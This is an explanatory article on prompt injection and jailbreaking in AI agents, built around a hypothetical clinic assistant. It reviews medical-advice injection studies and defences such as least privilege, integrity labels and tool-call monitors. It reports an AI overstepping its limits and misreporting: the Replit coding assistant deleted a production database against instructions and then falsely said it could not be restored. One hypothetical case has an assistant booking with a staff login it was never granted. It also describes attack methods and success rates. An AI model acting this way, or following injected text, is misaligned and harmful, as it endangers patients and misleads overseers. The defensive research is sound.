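# AI Security and AI Safety for Agents: Manipulation, Harmful Advice and the Search for a Common Framework

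## What security and safety mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material and uses tools to carry out tasks for a user. The tools might let it search the web, open a mailbox, run code or make a payment. The word "agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), gives a similar working description. That description covers chat assistants that connect to other services, browsing agents that navigate the open web, and coding agents that work in a programmer's own environment.

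An AI agent can cause harm through its actions or its content. A harmful action happens through a tool call, the model's request to use a tool, and might be a payment, a deletion or a leak of private records. Harmful content is anything harmful the agent says or writes, including advice that a person then follows. Both kinds of harm are studied in AI security and AI safety. AI security aims to protect a system, its data and its users against someone who tries to subvert it. AI safety aims to prevent harm from a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone attacked it. The two fields developed largely separately, and most of their working practices are older than agents.

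### What an agent takes in

An agent's developer writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user adds a request. As the agent works, web pages, emails, documents and tool results are added after these. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an article about a study by the software-security non-profit OWASP, says the root problem is that developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

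IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a small example. A developer builds a translation app by placing an instruction to translate from English to French before the user's input. A user who types a greeting gets it back in French. Another user types an order to ignore the directions above and print a taunt, and gets the taunt. The developer thought of the user's input as text to translate, but the model received a single passage containing two instructions, and its output followed the later one.

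Text that makes a model depart from its task in this way is a prompt injection. It is direct when it is in the user's own message, as in the translation app. It is indirect when it is in other material the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

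Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many computer vulnerabilities to the mixing of data with commands. In an SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks whose contents the database can never interpret as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Developers can make a successful prompt injection less likely by training the model or marking outside text as data, but it is quite possible that nobody will ever rule one out. Much of the security work on agents therefore focuses on the system around the model, such as labels that record whether data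 came from a trusted source and fixed checks that every tool call must pass.

### Two fields and their vocabularies

Security specialists usually divide security into three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that nobody alters the data or the way the system works without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a secure AI system as one that preserves all three in the face of intentional attack. Each security problem then involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. A threat model is a written description of what needs protection in a particular system, from whom, and what the attacker can do.

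Work on safety starts from the harm. Lin and colleagues define safety narrowly, as avoiding unintended harm, and treat anything with a malicious actor behind it as security. One of their examples of a safety failure is a model that gives a user incorrect medical advice because of limits in its training data. Other researchers count some security problems as safety problems. The broad definition, which covers harm with or without an attacker, is more useful for agents because the narrow one settles in advance whether safety work should deal with harm that an attacker initiates, which ought to stay an open question.

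Intent still matters to an engineer, because a defence built for accidents can fail against an opponent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to change the message, because she can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve doesn't have. However, if the message is a dose of medicine, Bob is in the same danger whether noise or Eve changed the number.

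The terms "AI safety" and "AI security" have separate histories. AI safety began with concerns about harm that involved no attacker. According to Lin and colleagues, from the mid-2000s the field focused mainly on hypothetical future systems with general or superhuman intelligence, and on alignment, the problem of keeping their goals in line with human values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, turned to accidents in machine learning systems, such as unwanted side effects and unsafe exploration, and treated security as a separate but closely related field. AI security grew out of computer security, whose practitioners had spent decades on flaws like SQL injection and started by assuming an attacker. As models spread, the meaning of "safety" widened, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covers malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks.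 Today "AI safety" may mean accidents alone or every harm that AI might do, including harm an attacker intends.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained or told it to refuse. The user might ask the model to play a character without rules, or encode the request to get past its safety training. A prompt injection makes a model depart from its task, and the output doesn't have to be something a model would normally refuse, as with the harmless taunt in the translation app.

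Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", has long objected to using it as a synonym for "jailbreaking" (Willison, 2024). Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* repeats Willison's distinction. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application, and works because the developer has combined trusted instructions with untrusted text. Willison holds that without this combination, an attack is not prompt injection.

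OWASP, whose risk lists many companies use as a baseline, classifies the terms differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* states that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection". OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by a testing-tool vendor, the new edition treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. OWASP's companion guide, *Input threats*, classifies jailbreaking in much the same way. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also classes jailbreaking as injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, which warns that this grouping can hide differences that matter when choosing a defence. IBM, like Willison, treats the two techniques as distinct, but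 says each can assist the other.

The grouping has some logic, since both techniques work through crafted input. Willison's test is also harder to apply to a deployed agent than it looks, because nearly every user message is joined to a developer's instructions. The two techniques then differ in their target, which is either the task the developer set or the refusals trained into the model. Still, the separate terms are worth keeping because a single word hides who is attacking whom. According to OWASP's own guide, the person who writes the prompt in a direct injection normally receives the output, so nobody else is affected, whereas in an indirect injection a third party fools the model and the user bears the consequences.

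### Five cases at one clinic

A hypothetical example shows the differences. A clinic gives its patients an assistant that can read their medical records, search the web, book appointments and send messages, and five things go wrong.

1. An attacker has hidden instructions on a health website. A patient asks about a rash, the assistant opens the page, and it sends patient records to an outside address.
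2. An attacker has hidden instructions on a page about pain relief. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a sore back, the assistant opens the page, and it recommends ibuprofen. For this patient the drug is contraindicated, meaning that their condition or their other medicines rule it out: the combination can cause serious bleeding.
3. A patient in distress wants information about medicines that the assistant ought to refuse, because the patient may use it for self-harm. A plain request would fail. The patient presents it as research for a novel, and the assistant answers.
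4. Nobody manipulates the assistant. It gives a patient wrong advice about a drug, because of gaps in its training data.
5. Nobody manipulates the assistant. A patient asks for an earlier appointment with a specialist, which the assistant has no permission to arrange. It finds a staff member's login in an old message, uses it, and makes the booking.

Case 1 is a security problem by any definition. The records are the asset, the owner of the hidden text is the adversary, and the harm is a loss of confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same attack on an email agent, in which a stranger sends a message instructing the agent to collect and forward sensitive mail.

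Case 4 is just as clearly a safety problem, because it has no adversary. OWASP's security list nevertheless covers it under misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading output credible enough to influence a decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the new edition. The ranking combined a vote among practitioners with a record of real incidents. Respan notes that misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. A possible explanation is that many security practitioners do not consider ordinary wrong answers their responsibility, however often they cause harm.

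Case 3 falls under safety because the patient asks for something that models are safety-trained to withhold. Whether it also falls under security depends on the dispute above about classification. Some security taxonomies now include misuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers' goals by the system property under attack. The OECD's summary lists these properties as availability, integrity and privacy. For generative models, the classification adds "misuse violations", which Cisco explains as attempts to get output that could harm other people. That description fits case 3 poorly, because the patient is the only person at risk.

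Case 5 is a safety failure because no attacker caused it, but the remedy is a security measure. A similar failure occurred in 2025, when a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it. An attacker using an injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed the deletion. Help Net Security relays OWASP's conclusion that containing accidental failures and containing attacks are the same job. The Frontier Model Forum also counts accidental harm from an agent's actions as part of agent security.

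| Case | Who manipulates the agent | What does the damage | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records sent out | A third party | An action | Plainly covers it | Covers the harm, seldom the attack |
| 2. Contraindicated drug | A third party | Words | Covers the attack, uncertain on the harm | Covers the harm, seldom the attack |
| 3. Request in disguise | The user | Words | Disputed | Plainly covers it |
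| 4. Wrong advice | Nobody | Words | Listed by OWASP, otherwise marginal | Plainly covers it |
| 5. Exceeded permissions | Nobody | An action | Covers it through limits on permissions | Plainly covers it |

Taken literally, the broad definition of safety covers all five rows, since each ends in harm from the system's behaviour. But it does little to identify who would catch the failure in practice. This becomes a problem in case 2, which has the same cause as case 1 and the same harm as case 4.

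A security engineer who traces case 2 finds a familiar attack, an untrusted page containing an instruction, but has more trouble finding the damage. No record left the clinic, nobody deleted anything, and no tool call went beyond the assistant's permissions. The assistant read a page and answered a question, which is what the clinic installed it to do. One can call the corrupted answer a loss of integrity, and OWASP gives a similar example, in which a chat application answers questions about cars from a website that an attacker has filled with invisible instructions, and the user gets false information. But OWASP also says in the same guide that with agents the main risk often shifts from offensive or forbidden text to hijacked actions, and several of the defences it recommends apply to tools and privileges.

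In case 2, a safety reviewer starts from the reply, which recommends a common painkiller in ordinary language. The patient asked a reasonable question and did not try to get round a refusal. Even if the reviewer checks the patient's record and sees the danger, the reply may be identical to one from case 4, with no trace of the poisoned page. Lin and colleagues would class the incident as a security breach that leads to a safety failure, which is accurate but does not help the reviewer spot the breach. Better medical training for the model, the natural remedy for case 4, may do nothing here, because the model may already give the right answer when the page is absent.

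## How manipulated input turns into harmful advice

In case 2, the patient comes to harm only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model changes its answer because of that text, and the patient believes the answer and takes the ibuprofen. None of these steps requires an unusual tool call, so a check on the assistant's actions has nothing to block.

### Where the attacker's text enters

Attackers can manipulate a model through the user's own message. Software that handles the message before it reaches the model, such as a browser extension or plug-in, can add text to it. When a patient asks about a sore back, the model may receive the question with an extra paragraph the patient never sees. This is a direct injection because the added text is in the user's message, even though someone else wrote it and the user is the victim. A developer who trusts user messages on the assumption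 that users can only fool themselves leaves the system vulnerable to this attack.

The text can also be in something the agent reads, such as the web page in case 2. A clinic's assistant reads much more than web pages. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point to clinical notes imported from other systems and to outside documents. Images can carry instructions too. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and added instructions to ignore the lesion. They put the instructions in the accompanying text or in the images themselves, sometimes in lettering too faint or small for a person to notice easily. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without the instructions and 89% with them. Hospitals often receive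 such images from outside providers, so an attacker might not need access to the hospital.

Many assistants also store facts about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to summarize the page, followed by one to remember the company behind it as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it will treat it as the user's own preference from then on, even if the user asks for a recommendation weeks later and has forgotten the click.

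### Instructions and fabricated evidence

Manipulated input can change a model's answer by including an instruction. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models real patient notes together with malicious instructions. With these instructions, GPT-4o suggested a dangerous drug combination for 61% of the patients, up from 1% with an ordinary prompt, and its vaccine recommendations fell from 88% to 6%.

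Fabricated evidence can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. The text might describe a trial that found the drug safe, or a panel of specialists who agreed that it was, and leave the model to draw the conclusion. This is harder to call a malfunction, because using such information is part of the model's job. A clinic connects its assistant to outside sources so that its answers can reflect new guidelines. The assistant in case 2 could stay on task, answer the patient's question from the material it found, and still recommend ibuprofen.

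*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) introduced MedMisBench, a benchmark for this kind of manipulation. Each item pairs a medical question that has a known answer with a plausible false claim that supports a wrong answer. The claim might be an invented contraindication or a false rule for reading a test result. It may be presented as a neutral statement, as something the patient believes, or as coming from an authority such as a guideline. The benchmark measures whether the model keeps the right answer.

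Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared text that instructs a model with text that tries to persuade it. They define prompt injection as text an attacker inserts to change a system's output, which covers both kinds. They tested single models and teams of agents that discuss a case before deciding, adding a single passage to exam-style patient cases. Two of the eight attacks gave the model instructions, and six tried to persuade it. Systems built on Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, switched from the correct answer to the attacker's in 22% to 29% of cases, and systems built on the older Llama 3.3 did so in 52% to 61%. Discussion did not reliably help, because every agent on the team had read the same passage.

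Existing defences worked much better against instructions than against false claims. For one of the team systems, the best available defence stopped both attacks that used instructions, with Qwen and with Llama, but a note attributing the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor, a tool that finds and removes injected instructions, flagged none of the MedMisBench texts, which contain no instructions.

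Sakib and colleagues then took the cases in which a system had followed the injected passage and asked the same model, separately, whether the patient's findings supported the passage. The model rejected it in 84% to 89% of these cases. Missing medical knowledge therefore explains few of these failures, which supports the suspicion that better medical training would do little for case 2. The model could identify the claim as unsupported, but did not apply that judgement when the claim was part of the record it was using to make a decision.

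They built a defence on this result. It separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from the clinical judgements in the record. It then checks each judgement against the findings, deletes the ones that fail, and asks the system to decide again. Attack success on the exam questions fell to between 4% and 7%. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in about 30% of cases. The defence also would not catch a false laboratory value, because it does not check the findings themselves.

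The defence can also reduce accuracy when outside information is true. When the researchers added a true note from specialists instead of a false one, the accuracy of one team system rose from 89% to 98%. With the defence on, it reached only 93%, because the defence deleted some true statements that the model could not confirm. A model that ignored every outside claim would completely resist fabricated evidence, but it would also ignore the new guideline.

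### Twelve scenarios and a thalidomide test

The best-known study of manipulated medical advice is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). It uses 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient consults a chatbot and an attacker wants the chatbot to recommend a particular substance. The mildest scenarios involve red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure. Others involve the opioid oxycodone for a cough or a tension headache, and the worst include thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

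Every dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, and the chatbot assessed it. In the third turn, the patient asked for treatment, and a program added the attacker's text to the patient's message. The chatbot then gave its main recommendation, and the attack counted as a success if that recommendation was unsafe or contraindicated. Finally, the patient asked about safety, and the chatbot gave follow-up advice.

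In seven scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's case to make the substance seem a reasonable choice. In the other five, which included the most dangerous drugs, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines. No scenario used both strategies, so the study cannot show which is stronger.

The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three lightweight commercial models, with and without the injection, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%). Among the controls, 4 replies (3.7%) were unsafe.

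| Model | Unsafe advice at the main recommendation | Unsafe advice two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The last column matters because a cautious patient might ask whether the drug is safe before taking it. The simulated patient did ask, and in most dialogues the bad advice remained afterwards. The opioid results somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because 10 of the 36 controls, which had no attacker, also contained the bad advice at the sixth turn, though in a milder form. Half of the attacked opioid dialogues still contained it at that point.

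The paper's figures by level of harm contain an error. Its table lists four "high" harm scenarios and five "extremely high" ones, which at nine attacked dialogues per scenario should give 36 and 45 dialogues. The results instead list 45 high-harm dialogues with 42 successful attacks, and 36 extremely high-harm dialogues with 33. The two labels look swapped. If so, the success rate for the most dangerous scenarios is 93.3%, not the 91.7% in the abstract. The paper also gives two different counts of unsafe replies in the control results, 4 in one passage and 1 in another. Neither error changes the main finding, since the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every level of harm.

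Lightweight models are usually weaker than a company's best, so Lee and colleagues ran a smaller test in October 2025 on the flagship models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. Code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message, and the conversation continued to the fourth turn. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Without the injection, none of the three recommended it. In the one attack that failed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to use the injected content and then corrected itself.

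Five runs per model can show that an attack works, but not how often it would work. They also do not show that newer models are weaker. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times in the main experiment, but the researchers had refined the attack by the time of the five-run tests and placed it at the start of the conversation.

### The browser or the model

A security analyst could object that the flagship test assumes an attacker who already has most of the control they need. Someone who can run code in the patient's browser can rewrite the answer on the screen, or send the conversation to their own model and display its replies. On this view, the vulnerability is in the browser, and no change to GPT-5 would protect the patient. Much the same objection applies to the main experiment, where a program also altered the patient's messages on their way to the model.

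A safety analyst would reply that a model should refuse to recommend thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, no matter who asks or what studies they cite. The danger to the foetus is the same whether the request comes from the patient, a browser extension or a web page. The control runs also suggest that the models could avoid recommending the drug when nobody manipulated their input.

The security analyst is right that in this particular attack, the attacker does not need the model to harm patients. But the experiment also showed that a short piece of text in a model's input could override a well-known contraindication. That weakness matters most when an attacker can reach the model's input but not the patient's screen, as when someone plants text on a web page.

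Planted pages may succeed less than 94% of the time. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), by a different group from the JAMA Network Open team, tested 13 open models with attacks either in the user's question or in a document supplied with it. When the attack was in the question, a judge model rated between 64% and 98.5% of the answers as severely harmful, depending on the model. When it was in a document, the range was 1.6% to 64%, and all 13 models gave a smaller share of severely harmful answers. Less severe harm was still common. Only 1.6% of Qwen-2.5-32B's answers to document attacks were severely harmful, but 59% were at least moderately harmful.

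The two sets of attacks used different medical questions, so the position of the text may not explain the whole gap. Lee, Jang and Choi also counted an answer as harmful whenever the judge's verdict was unreadable, which raises the rates. They made sure that the poisoned document always reached the model, whereas on the live web the agent would first have to open the attacker's page.

All the models in these two studies have newer successors. The nearest thing to a replication on a 2026 model is again by Sakib and colleagues, who ran the poisoned documents from *MPIB* through a team of agents built on Qwen3.8-27B. About 26% of the answers were at least moderately harmful, compared with 53% to 61% for the older Qwen models in the original test. The judge and the sample differed, so this is only weak evidence of progress, but it shows that the problem had not gone away. The thalidomide result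 applies to the models of October 2025 and should not be read as a success rate for the flagship models of late 2026.

### What the patient sees and does

A wrong answer does little damage if it looks wrong. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) studied how manipulated answers read. They hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images given to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Some instructions made the model leave out a disease, and others made it recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug.

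Without an injection, no answer recommended nifedipine. One version of the attack, hidden in the letters, produced the recommendation in all 50 answers. None of them mentioned an instruction, and the drug appeared among other ordinary options. Another version worked in 35 of 50 letters, and in 30 answers the model revealed the attack by citing a prescribing note from the institution.

Two physicians then reviewed 234 of the model's answers. They flagged almost none of the answers that left out a disease, which contain no false statement to catch, only general reassurance in place of the diagnosis. They flagged most of the drug recommendations that came from altered images. The physicians were checking judgements that an automated reviewer had made from the answers alone, so a doctor with the patient's letter open might notice a missing tumour. A patient who doesn't already know the answer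 has much less to compare it with.

The manipulation was often easier to detect in Gemma's internal activity than in its answers. Hauke and colleagues used a second model to translate that activity into plain language, which an automated reviewer then read. For one version of the omission attack on letters, the reviewer flagged 49 of 50 cases from the internal activity and 2 of 50 from the answers. The drug attack, which had worked every time, was the hardest attack on letters to detect. The reviewer flagged only 7 of 50 cases from the internal activity and none from the answers.

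The last step depends on whether the person follows the advice. Giving real patients manipulated advice in an experiment would be unethical, so the best evidence comes from mistakes that AI tools make without an attacker. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a tool that advised clinicians in African primary healthcare. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of its responses, or 7.8%. They judged that the clinicians had fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42 and not acted on 48. Trained staff therefore completely stopped fewer than half of them. A patient alone at home would probably stop fewer still, although the study did not test that.

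### Attempts on the live web

The studies so far took place in a laboratory or, in the African study, without an attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on injections planted on real websites. A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found 15,387 of them on 11,722 pages, about 87% of them invisible to a human visitor. Many were pranks, or attempts by site owners to keep AI systems from copying their content. There were 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations, for instance by promoting a product or demanding a positive review, and only 13 attempts to extract data. Attempts to influence what an agent says about someone or something thus outnumbered attempts to steal information by more than a hundred to one, even though data theft is the standard example in security writing.

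Few of the injections worked when Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize each page in a sample of 100. Small models followed the injected text in 4.2% of trials and commercial closed models in 0.6%. The rate for small models rose to 8% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes the formatting that shows the instruction was hidden. These rates are far below those in the medical studies, and a likely reason is that the injections were crude. A few dozen templates account for 95% of them, and 99% are simply instructions to abandon the task.

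However, the search looked for known phrases of this kind, which fabricated evidence need not contain. An invented clinical trial on a health website looks like any other false claim online, so a search for injections would miss it. The low success rates describe the attacks that are easiest to find and do not show that persuasive ones are rare.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It found websites trying to make AI assistants promote their business over others, including one elaborate text that an automated marketing tool had apparently written. Attempts at data theft were few and unsophisticated. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This rise does not appear to include manipulated recommendations, because Google uses "malicious" only for theft and destruction and classifies promotion as search engine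 optimisation.

The clearest evidence of manipulated recommendations comes from Microsoft's study of the memory buttons. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different such prompts in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One health service asked assistants to remember it as a source of expertise. The effect varied between assistants, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

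The worst outcomes that Microsoft describes, such as a small firm losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends something. This may help, but the safety question in the study by Lee and colleagues often failed to change the bad advice. None of the three web studies identifies a person who was harmed by following manipulated advice. Such a person would be hard to find, because a patient who bled after taking ibuprofen would have little reason to suspect a web page that only the assistant had read.

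## Security controls on an agent's actions and why they miss its words

Security engineers can stop an agent that has read a malicious page from doing damage with its tools. Their controls would prevent case 1, the leak of patient records, even if the page completely fooled the model. In case 2, the same controls would either let the ibuprofen recommendation through or stop the assistant from telling patients anything it learned on the web, because checking where data came from and what a tool call would do with it doesn't establish whether a sentence is true.

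### A threat model for the clinic assistant

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, set out the threat model that is now standard in research on these controls. It protects the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and messages, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. The developer's instructions and the user's own messages count as trusted, and everything else as untrusted. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep adjusting the attack. For the clinic assistant, the model might look like this:

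| Part of the threat model | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | Patients' records, the appointment book, messages that go out in a patient's name |
| Trusted data | The clinic's instructions, the patient's own messages, the clinic's own records |
| Untrusted data | Web pages, incoming messages, outside documents |
| What the attacker can do | Put any text on a page the assistant may open, study the system, revise the text after a failure |
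| What the attacker cannot do | Alter the model, the clinic's instructions or the checks on tool calls |
| Forbidden outcomes | A record reaches someone with no right to see it; the assistant books, cancels or sends something the patient did not ask for |

Whether to trust the clinic's own records is a judgement call. Narisetty and colleagues treat every retrieved document as untrusted, whereas *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a company's internal database as an example of a trusted source. The table treats the clinic's records as trusted, which is risky if they include notes imported from elsewhere.

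Nothing in the table forbids bad advice, and researchers usually leave it out on purpose. In *Progent*, a system that controls tool calls, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue that all of an agent's external effects occur through those calls, so they are the natural place to enforce security. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". On this view, the damage is an action that nobody authorised, such as a leaked record or a money transfer, and a harmful sentence from a chatbot is a different kind of failure. This describes case 1 well, but in case 2 the external effect, a patient taking ibuprofen, occurs through the agent's reply.

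### How the controls stop a leak

The assistant in Case 1 is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using permissions the outsider lacks. The attacker cannot open the clinic's records, but the assistant can. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a blog post by a browser-security specialist at Microsoft, uses the term for a browser agent that mistakes the text of a web page for its user's instructions.

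Least privilege can limit the damage by giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A patient can open only their own record, so an assistant working for that patient should be able to open only that one. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend enforcing this limit when the system retrieves the data, before any record reaches the model. An instruction in the system prompt is not enough, because someone can manipulate the model into ignoring it. They also recommend refusing every tool call that no rule permits.

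With these limits, the attacker in case 1 could get at most one patient's record. To protect that record too, the system must account for what the assistant has read. Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, does this with two rules. A program that reads untrusted data drops to the integrity level of that data, and a program at a low level may not change anything at a higher level. Under these rules, an agent's model that has read untrusted text can no longer authorise a consequential action.

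The model cannot enforce these rules on itself, because it is the part the attacker fools. Enforcement is instead the job of a reference monitor, a fixed check outside the model that every tool call must pass. Anderson, who described the idea in 1972, required that the monitor be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify.

In case 1, the assistant starts with the clinic's instructions and the patient's question, both trusted. Its trust level drops when it opens the health website, which is untrusted. Hidden text on the page then causes the model to request a tool call that would send the patient's record to an outside address. Sending a message requires trusted inputs, so the monitor blocks the call and the record is not sent.

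### The integrity rule

The rule has an exact form. Let I(x) be the integrity level of a piece of data x, with 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted, the two labels that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes as the usual choice. Let R(a) be the level that an action a requires, and let X(a) be the set of everything that influenced the choice of the action or its details. The monitor allows a only if

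min { I(x) : x ∈ X(a) } ≥ R(a)

The monitor allows an action only if the lowest integrity label among its inputs meets the level the action requires. In case 1, the inputs are the clinic's instructions, the patient's question and the record, all at level 1, and the health page, at level 0. The lowest label is 0 but sending a message requires 1, so the monitor blocks the call, however persuasive the hidden text was.

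A similar confidentiality rule would also block the call, because the recipient at the outside address is not authorized to read the record. Costa and colleagues note that this rule alone does not prevent injections, since an attacker could still trigger an action that leaks nothing, but it limits the data an injection can leak.

It is hard to tell which sentences in a model's input shaped its output, so the simplest systems treat everything the model has read as an influence. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) also counts whatever determined that a step would run. If the assistant books an appointment only when a web page says a specialist is available, the booking depends on the page. The system also keeps its labels when the assistant saves text, so text from an untrusted page stays untrusted and cannot drive a later payment or message. This would help against the memory prompts that Microsoft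 found, provided the system had labelled them as untrusted.

Strict enforcement also blocks legitimate tasks, because people often want agents to act on outside information. If a patient asks the assistant to find a pharmacy's address online and send it a message, the rule forbids this just as it forbids the leak. Girrens and Wang tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections. When they switched on the checks for integrity and confidentiality, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53% to 29%.

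Designers can recover some of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In SPA, that model writes a complete plan before the agent reads any outside data, and even without the label checks, attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores untrusted text in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading it. To get information about the text, the main model can query a second model that has no tools and can only answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may allow an action to depend on that answer, because an attacker who controls only a yes or no has little influence. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo.

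The yes-or-no device works better for tool calls than for medical advice. Whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen is a yes-or-no question, and one wrong answer is enough to cause the harm in case 2.

### The same rule applied to a reply

The monitor can treat a reply as another action with its own required level. When the assistant in case 2 answers the question about a sore back, its inputs include the poisoned page, so the lowest input label is 0. The recommendation reaches the patient if the clinic has set the required level for replies at 0, but the monitor blocks the reply if that level is 1.

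The stricter setting would also block an answer drawn from an accurate page. If one open web page about pain relief is poisoned and another is accurate, both still carry the label 0. The other inputs are the same, so the rule must give the same verdict on both replies. Summarising a page does not raise its label. Girrens and Wang treat a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted too, since otherwise an attacker could make text trusted by having a model rewrite it. The clinic can therefore allow every summary of an untrusted page, including manipulated ones, or forbid them all. A more capable model would not change this, because the verdict depends only on the labels.

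Existing systems differ on whether to check replies to the user. Costa and colleagues treat replies as inconsequential and check their policies before tool calls, although they say a developer could check replies too. Girrens and Wang's system checks replies and replaces any part that breaks the policy with a redaction marker. In case 2, a strict policy would show the patient a marker instead of the advice, whether the page had recommended ibuprofen or warned against it.

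The strict setting may still be right for a narrow subject. A clinic could require its assistant to take advice about medicines only from the clinic's own drug reference, while letting it use the web for opening hours and directions. The assistant could not use new guidelines for that advice until someone added them to the reference. The clinic would also need a way to recognise which replies are about medicines, because source labels do not identify a reply's subject.

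### Progent and the limits of action controls

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, applies least privilege to each task separately. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, including their arguments. For a patient who wants to move an appointment, the list might permit only changes to that patient's booking. Ordinary code then blocks any tool call that is not on the list.

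As the agent learns more, the language model can propose changes to the list. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new list would permit anything the old one did not. Progent applies reductions automatically but requires approval for additions, so an injection that manipulates the language model cannot extend the agent's permissions without anyone being asked. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues set it to approve every addition, as a careless user might.

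Results like this need some caution, because an attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack around it. Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier study of twelve model-level defences, which train the model or filter its text. Attack success was originally reported as near zero for most of them, but it rose above 90% for most when the researchers used adaptive attacks, tailored to each defence.

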